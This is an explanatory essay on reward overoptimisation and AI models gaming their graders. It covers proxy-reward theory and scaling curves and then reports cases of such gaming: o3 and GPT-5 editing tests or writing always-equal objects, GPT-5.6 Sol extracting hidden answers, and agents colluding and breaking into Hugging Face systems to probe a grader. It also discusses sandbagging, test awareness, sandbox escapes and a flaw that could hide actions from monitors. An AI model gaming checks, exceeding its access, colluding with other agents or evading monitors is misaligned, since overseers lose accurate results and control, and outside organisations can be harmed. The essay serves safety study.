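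One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But the optimised cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited indefinitely.

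They found the same pattern in all five of their environments. The figures are true rewards, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Best result with a limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
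| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The limits in the last column are penalties for moving away from the base policy, and the paper includes a theorem about how much they can guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the ratio of each outcome's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over outcomes drawn from the new policy, minus one. It penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

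The formula gives a partial answer to how strong is too strong. A quantiliser that keeps the top fraction q makes each surviving action 1/q times as likely, so its χ² is 1/q − 1. If the proxy's scores are normally distributed, the guarantee of doing better than the base policy holds only above these correlations:

| Options kept | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| Best half | 0.60 |
| Best 10% | 0.81 |
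| Best 1% | 0.963 |
| Best 0.1% | 0.994 |

This is a worst case, and a proxy with a lower correlation may still work well. In the opening example, the correlation between score and value is only 0.71, yet selection helps at every strength because the errors are random. Designers need to know more about the errors than their average size before relying on stronger selection than the table allows.

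How well the penalty works also depends on what it measures. Language-model developers usually compare the probabilities of each action, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that comparing the situations a policy ends up in worked better in all four environments where the two differ. For example, giving a patient slightly less insulin each time hardly changes any single action, but it eventually moves their glucose far outside the healthy range.

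### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the founding measurements. Finding out when a language model's answers start getting worse would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

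The gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the true reward rises at the start, and β is how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide as answers get more unusual.

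For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 answers, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance. The gain disappears at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Because α/β is in the exponent, small improvements in the proxy can move the peak a long way. Cutting β from one-half of α to one-third would move the peak to about 7.4 times its previous KL divergence.

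Gao and his co-authors found that larger proxies had a smaller β, while the α for reinforcement learning hardly depended on size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

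A larger language model did not exploit the proxy sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold rewards at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about capability, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its grader deliberately. Gao and his co-authors warned that the curves might not hold for a model that was.

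Independent normal errors cannot explain these results, because the gold reward would then have kept rising, as true value did in the best-of-1,000 example. Gao and his co-authors think the proxies went wrong on answers unlike those they had learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long.

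This explanation suggests retraining the proxy as the answers change. If developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a fresh proxy at each one, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total is d(α − β ln d + β ln k), so retraining on fresh labels adds βd ln k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at each stage, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. A KL penalty was less useful in these experiments, where it acted like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the true reward available at a given distance.

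### What later experiments found

The rise and fall also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. But a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. This matters for predictions far past the peak, where the quadratic falls much faster.

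Gao and his co-authors had found no clean rule for the effect of the proxy's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat alignment as choosing among options whose true rewards are independent and normal, using M comparisons between pairs. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, K as the KL divergence, and p as the share of options relevant to a given question, they prove that:

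true gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The first limit applies because a policy close to the original can't be much better than it. The second applies because comparisons give information only about the options compared, and having a limited number of options limits how good the best one can be. Optimising beyond roughly ln(pM) nats therefore requires information that the proxy doesn't have.

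They tested the second limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. In the theory's simplest form, this 500-fold increase in data raises the peak by only about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fitted the results almost as well as growth proportional to the square root of log M. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train a new policy, so they do not show whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

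This theory sets an upper limit on how good the outcome can be, but does not address how bad it can be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses the harm with a related model. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimises for consequences over a large space of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability.

The most recent experiments show that it is hard to predict which grader will stay reliable as optimisation grows. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as graders. Some graders gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. A larger grader with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard.

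On a fixed set of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered immediately. But the immediate judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writer's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501. At the same late point, a writer trained with an untrained version of that judge was rated 542. The untrained version was right only 60 per cent of the time on the fixed test, compared with 83 per cent after training. Some half-trained judges also worked better than fully trained ones.

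Raychev and colleagues point out that the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, if accuracy on ordinary examples can lead a designer to choose the wrong grader, the designer can't rely on it alone to set a safe limit on optimisation. Gillen's rule for choosing q avoids this problem only by assuming the worst about where the errors are.

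### When somebody can measure the peak

These experiments support Shah's side of the dispute more than the theorems do. In the language-model experiments, the decline was usually gradual and came later with better proxies, and in at least one case researchers predicted its course well beyond their initial data. Designers could plan around a decline that predictable. The theorems also refute the claim that strong optimisation must ruin every imperfect proxy, because a proxy with independent, light-tailed errors remains worth optimising at any strength.

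But designers rarely know that their errors are independent, and the declines suggest that errors in language models are not. When errors are linked to what the search finds, the safe amount of optimisation depends on details that may appear only after the search has gone too far, a conclusion much closer to Yudkowsky's view.

Every researcher who located a peak had something to check the answers against. The gold model stood in for the true objective, but it was also a proxy. Laidlaw and his co-authors did not report a language model trained directly on their gold reward because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that reward too. Developers can ask people to judge short answers or stories at intervals during training and stop training when the judgements stop improving, but they can't do this for a plan whose results nobody can assess.

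Even a good check may measure the wrong thing. These curves all show average quality, which can keep improving while a rare disaster becomes more likely.

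## Whether trained AI systems look for loopholes

The language models in the overoptimisation experiments were too weak to manipulate their graders on purpose. Yudkowsky expects more capable systems to look for their graders' errors, while Turner and Pope expect a well-trained agent to pursue mostly what its training rewarded and to have no reason to look for flaws. Researchers have had better evidence on this since 2025, because models now write and run code and can often read, edit or replace the program that scores them.

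### Cheating that the model can recognise

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3's program found that answer inside the running scoring code and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

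An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of them o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

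These counts may be too low. In a batch of runs by another model, a check of unusually high scores found three cases of cheating and an AI reviewer found four, with two cases found by both. If the two methods are independent, the true number was probably about six (3 × 4 ÷ 2), one more than the five they found between them.

Older systems that exploited their scores had no way to determine what people intended. For example, METR notes that the AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for. Modern language models have such knowledge. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so part of the cheating may have come from misunderstanding.

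Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference on one RE-Bench task, according to METR figures reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The model cheated in 80 per cent of 20 runs with the original instructions, and in 95 per cent when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the rise could easily be chance. When the instructions instead presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 70 per cent of 20 runs, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

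METR also paid people to get high scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Some models cheat more than others. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports a separate set of tests in which o3 cheated by far the most, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More capable models therefore don't always cheat more, and developers' training choices must matter too.

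### Tests that an honest model cannot pass

It can be difficult to tell a cheat from a clever solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The tasks are adapted from two existing collections of coding problems, LiveCodeBench (self-contained puzzles) and SWE-bench (real faults in large software projects). Each problem has a written description and some tests. An AI model altered the tests so that they contradicted the description.

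For example, if the description implies that f(2) is 4, the "one-off" version changes the test to require 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so f(2) has to be 4 and 5 at once. Each version had 103 puzzles and 349 project tasks. The strictest instructions told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so an honest model would score zero.

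GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off project tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting versions, the rate depended heavily on the set-up:

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, loose instructions | up to 92% | over 85% |
| Puzzles, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Projects, with an option to call in a person | 9% | 12% |

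Conflicting instructions don't fully explain the cheating. The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed was obeying half of the request. But both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when another version dropped the demand to pass the tests.

Calling in a person ended the task. Without that option, the models had to keep working, and after each attempt they received a report of which tests had failed. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore seems to come from having to continue when there is nothing legitimate left to do. The option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

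The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also wrote objects that counted as equal to anything, code that gave special answers to particular tests, and functions that counted how often a test called them so that they could return something different the second time.

Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, which worked well against models that relied on editing them but did not stop the other ways of cheating. This is a small example of the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem that worries Carlsmith. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary problems.

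The benchmark measures what a model does when it cannot get a high score honestly. Impossible tasks are unusual, so the 76 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work.

### A result that depends on what counts as cheating

By June 2026 cheating was making it hard for METR to say how capable a model was. METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results:

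| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed test information that the model was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

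METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The difficulty of measuring capability also affects attempts to limit a system by its strength. The figures do show how much cheating can inflate a measurement, since a grader that missed it would have credited the model with a time horizon more than 20 times as long. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the cheating was far from evenly spread across tasks.

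There are reasons for caution about METR's results too. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### How training rewards a loophole

A model gets no reward for its score in METR's tests, so METR treats the cheating as something the model learned earlier, in training environments where cheating earned a reward.

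OpenAI later found examples of this in its own training records. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the page it was using had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

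A simple model shows why such cases matter. Suppose a model cheats in one attempt in 1,000, cheating always succeeds, and honest attempts succeed with probability s. Developers keep the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. Each round then multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/s:

| Honest attempts that succeed | Cheating after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
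| 80% | 0.13% | 0.20% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.8% | 51% |
| 5% | 2% | 89% | almost 100% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real training is more complicated and mixes many kinds of task, but the table shows that the effect of a loophole depends on how often the model can succeed without cheating. On tasks it can usually do, cheating stays rare for a long time. On tasks it nearly always fails, a rare trick soon becomes its normal behaviour, and if the task is impossible, cheating is the only behaviour that training can reward.

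In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that reports success. They then used rewards to train it on coding tasks from Claude's training, choosing tasks they knew were open to such tricks.

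The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of much more serious misbehaviour, which it had not been trained to do. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary training from human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

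The researchers then changed the instructions in training to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

The scoring function was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. If a model cheats when it understands that its developers object, each reward strengthens its readiness to act against them, but if they have given permission, the reward strengthens its tendency to do what they have allowed. Permission brings the training closer to the non-adversarial principle, because the model no longer has to oppose its developers to succeed.

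This result is useful, but it doesn't make the score a better measure, because a model that cheats with permission still hands over code that doesn't work. The researchers also gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose the vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows what can follow from learning to cheat but not how often that happens in normal training.

### The Hugging Face incident

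In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The actions make more sense as attempts to get a high score on the test.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a hidden string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, because the weakness does not give access to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

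OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

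Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that a second grader would check how they had obtained each flag, though OpenAI had never switched on such a check. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this grader, and broke into Hugging Face partly to learn how the grader worked.

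The agents were therefore optimising against a grader that existed only in their reasoning, and their search still did real damage. This goes further than Turner's example of an agent trying to mislead the long-dead Einstein.

METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the two motives overlap, since records of earlier attempts could also reveal how the scorer works. OpenAI says in its own report that the agents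 were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score in a way nobody had intended.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be deceptive. Such objections rarely changed what the group did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

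The agents cooperated more than we would expect if each cared only about its own score. Several gave up their remaining chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. OpenAI trains its models to work together using an official tool, and believes that the habit carried over to the improvised messages.

But the incident is still a clear case of optimising for a score. No honest plan can succeed on an impossible task, so a search that continues can succeed only by finding something its designers do not want. *Corrigibility* had objected to running any search whose success would do harm, and OpenAI had unknowingly run one. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93 per cent came from the 22 per cent that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

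OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. This supports the view that designers could avoid such trouble by removing impossible tasks, limiting how long an agent keeps trying, and accepting "this can't be done" as an answer. But impossible tasks are not always easy to identify. OpenAI says that the scale of its training and small faults in its systems make it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution.

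### Habits or a search for flaws

A model might cheat by repeating tricks that training rewarded, or by examining each new task for weaknesses. Repeating tricks should help it cheat only where the old tricks, or similar ones, still work. If it examines each task, it could find weaknesses that neither it nor its developers have seen before.

Some evidence suggests that models cheat out of habit. On one coding task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like behaviour left over from training. OpenAI says that the vast majority of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in a software project's history, which requires little ingenuity. Small changes in instructions also have a large effect on the behaviour, which suggests that particular situations trigger it.

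An error in a grader can shape a model even when the model isn't looking for errors, because training reinforces the behaviour that the grader wrongly rewards. OpenAI trained one of its models with a reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and other mischievous creatures. According to MIRI, the trained model learned to mention such creatures, and its answers were then used to train new models, until several of them were fixated on creatures.

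The Hugging Face agents did something much closer to a search. They had only read about the grader they faced, and they formed theories about it, tested them and changed course when a theory failed. Their whole plan could not have come from a single habit learned in training.

The two explanations are compatible if training rewards a habit of searching, as the sceptic in the argument about liemonds suggested. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the loopholes it has seen models use, but its review found that cheating became more common during the training that led to the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased in one of the training runs.

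The defender's argument that training can strengthen only behaviour it rewards still holds, because training did reward the behaviour in OpenAI's examples. The examples count against the hope that training on a score will usually produce an agent that cares about the task itself. They don't refute Turner's claim that an agent that truly valued the task would have no reason to deceive its own judgement, since nobody has shown that any of these models truly valued the task.

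### How often it happens in practice

None of these experiments measures ordinary use. The most reassuring figure is probably the 0.7 per cent on METR's large set of software tasks, because those tasks were solvable and nobody had selected them to encourage cheating. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively harmless, since the programs usually failed in obvious ways and the model openly explained what it was doing.

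Developers can also greatly reduce loophole-seeking. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's public coding product could cut the rate more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. On ImpossibleBench, the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

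But a reduction in one setting may not carry over to another. Strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating to 1 per cent on conflicting puzzles, but similar instructions still left it at 54 per cent on the larger projects. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, automated reviewers also did worse on projects, catching 42 to 65 per cent of the cheating, compared with 86 to 89 per cent on puzzles. One reviewer accepted a cheat because the model had described it as keeping the software compatible with older versions.

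Instructions also don't remove the learned tendency, so a developer who wants to remove it has to change the training. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for, so METR suggests that when a monitor finds an exploit, developers fix the scoring function rather than penalise the model.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that investigators can't tell whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour by testing the finished model before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

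## Whether the strength of optimisation can be known in advance

An AI design that is safe only up to some strength of optimisation requires an upper bound on the optimisation it will face, just as a lift requires one on the load it will carry. A best estimate is not enough, because the real value will often exceed it.

Designers need bounds on what the system can do, what it has access to (the tools, networks and people it can reach), and how fast either can change. Ability and access can change independently. Dragan's coding model became dangerous when its trainers let it run experiments without review, although its ability had not changed.

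### Trends in ability

The best evidence that ability is predictable comes from averages over many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has also risen steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending either curve would have given a fair idea of how good the next model would be on average.

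The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in cybersecurity, but had to keep revising its estimate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model moved this figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results on software tasks implied 4.2. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

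A safety limit also has to hold for a model's most dangerous ability, which may be far above its average. METR (2026) notes that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. AISI estimates that the same model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. So a model may be hopeless at Yudkowsky's coffee errand but much better at finding weaknesses in the computer that runs it.

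Some abilities may not show up in any trend before a model has them. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* defines emergent abilities as those that large language models have and small ones lack, and argues that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The shortage of long tasks is a large part of the problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's expanded collection took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

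AISI had only six tasks of that length, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. A model with a true success rate of 61 per cent on such tasks would still pass six unrelated ones about one time in 20. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a fairly wide range of ability on these tasks, and it puts no upper limit on the model's ability on longer ones.

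AISI also deliberately limits the models in its tests. To keep results comparable, it uses simple supporting software and allows only 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. In its simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Anyone with a larger token budget can therefore get more optimisation out of the same model than the standard test measured.

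Some errors make models look stronger than they are. According to METR (2026), uncertainty about how long people need for each task tends to inflate the 50 per cent horizons of the most capable models. One method of correcting for this lowers them by about 30 per cent, though METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A reported horizon of 16 hours might really be as short as 6.4 hours. Overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it for somebody who needs an upper bound.

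A bound can also become outdated without a new model coming out. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which in three of ten attempts completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can establish an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the risks OpenAI was still learning to evaluate.

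A model that can tell when somebody is testing it could choose when to underperform. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or lying about what it had done. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The tests measured behaviour rather than ability, but a model that behaves differently in tests could also perform differently in them.

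The same doubt applies to a more recent result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "honeypot" tests, which gave models a very hard or impossible cyber task and a tempting way to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original benchmark. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never tried, and still solved some of the tasks honestly. The improvement could be due to better training or to Astra having learned to recognise honeypots.

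However, recent models have not learned to pass every test. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled its release. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company now wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds for such recognition.

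### What a system can reach

Developers can misjudge what a model has access to, although access should be easier to bound than ability because they decide what to connect. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations depended on a false assumption about which options the models had, and perfect knowledge of the models' abilities would not have corrected it.

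OpenAI made a similar mistake two months later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the company's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The omnipotence test is meant to expose guesses such as the assumption that a model has no internet access.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when a developer runs many test environments. If each environment has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious configuration error, a developer who runs 5,000 independently configured environments has a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one.

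A limit on a system's access also depends on its ability, since a more capable system can find more ways out. During its pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool. METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

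OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and keeps using its strongest models to attack its own barriers. These attacks are a sensible way to test a barrier against the optimisation it currently faces. But a stronger model may find a route that the previous one missed, so OpenAI has to repeat them for each new model.

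### How fast the bounds move

Shah's case for limited robustness assumed that progress would be continuous, and the record so far mostly supports that assumption. The time horizon METR measures has grown for years without a leap from harmless to unlimited capability. Two models surprised AISI by exceeding the trend, but that trend was already steep.

But planning around a smooth curve requires knowing its doubling time. If a design stays safe until task length reaches eight times its present level, it would stay safe for 24 months on AISI's November estimate but only 14 on its February one. AISI shortened its estimate by more than 40 per cent in about three months, so a developer relying on the first figure would have had ten months less to prepare than expected.

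Developers also see progress in steps, with each new model. If a company produces a new model every three months and task length doubles every 4.7 months, each model can on average complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as the last. The company needs at least that much safety margin before it starts training the next model, and more in case the model exceeds the trend.

OpenAI's thresholds show how quickly this can happen. It released its first model with "High" cyber capability in February 2026 and designated Astra as "Critical", the next level up, about seven months later. It also had little warning. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that tests over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability.

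The pace may change again. Mint's *Explained* reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress could then outpace work on monitoring and safety. If this forecast is right, past doubling times will be a poor guide to future ones.

### Safeguards tied to thresholds

The safety policies of the leading AI companies apply the case for limited robustness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what they share, including conditions for halting if the safeguards are inadequate and tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, typically run before deployment, during training and after deployment. A company following such a policy has to show that its safeguards are good enough for the abilities it has measured, not that its model would be safe at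 any strength.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up entirely new routes, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

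Astra was the first model to reach that level. It got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and asked experts to assess the model. These results could show that Astra had passed the threshold, but not by how much.

OpenAI then had to guard against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, added monitors that can stop a task, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with known kinds of trickery, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The access limits and monitors have to catch the rest. Pope's distinction matters here because a malicious user can study the failures and try again.

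OpenAI regards the monitors as a second layer. It wrote that "these safeguards cannot replace good alignment", and hopes future models will never trigger them. This is very close to Yudkowsky's rule that cages come second, except that OpenAI released Astra while it still considered the monitors necessary.

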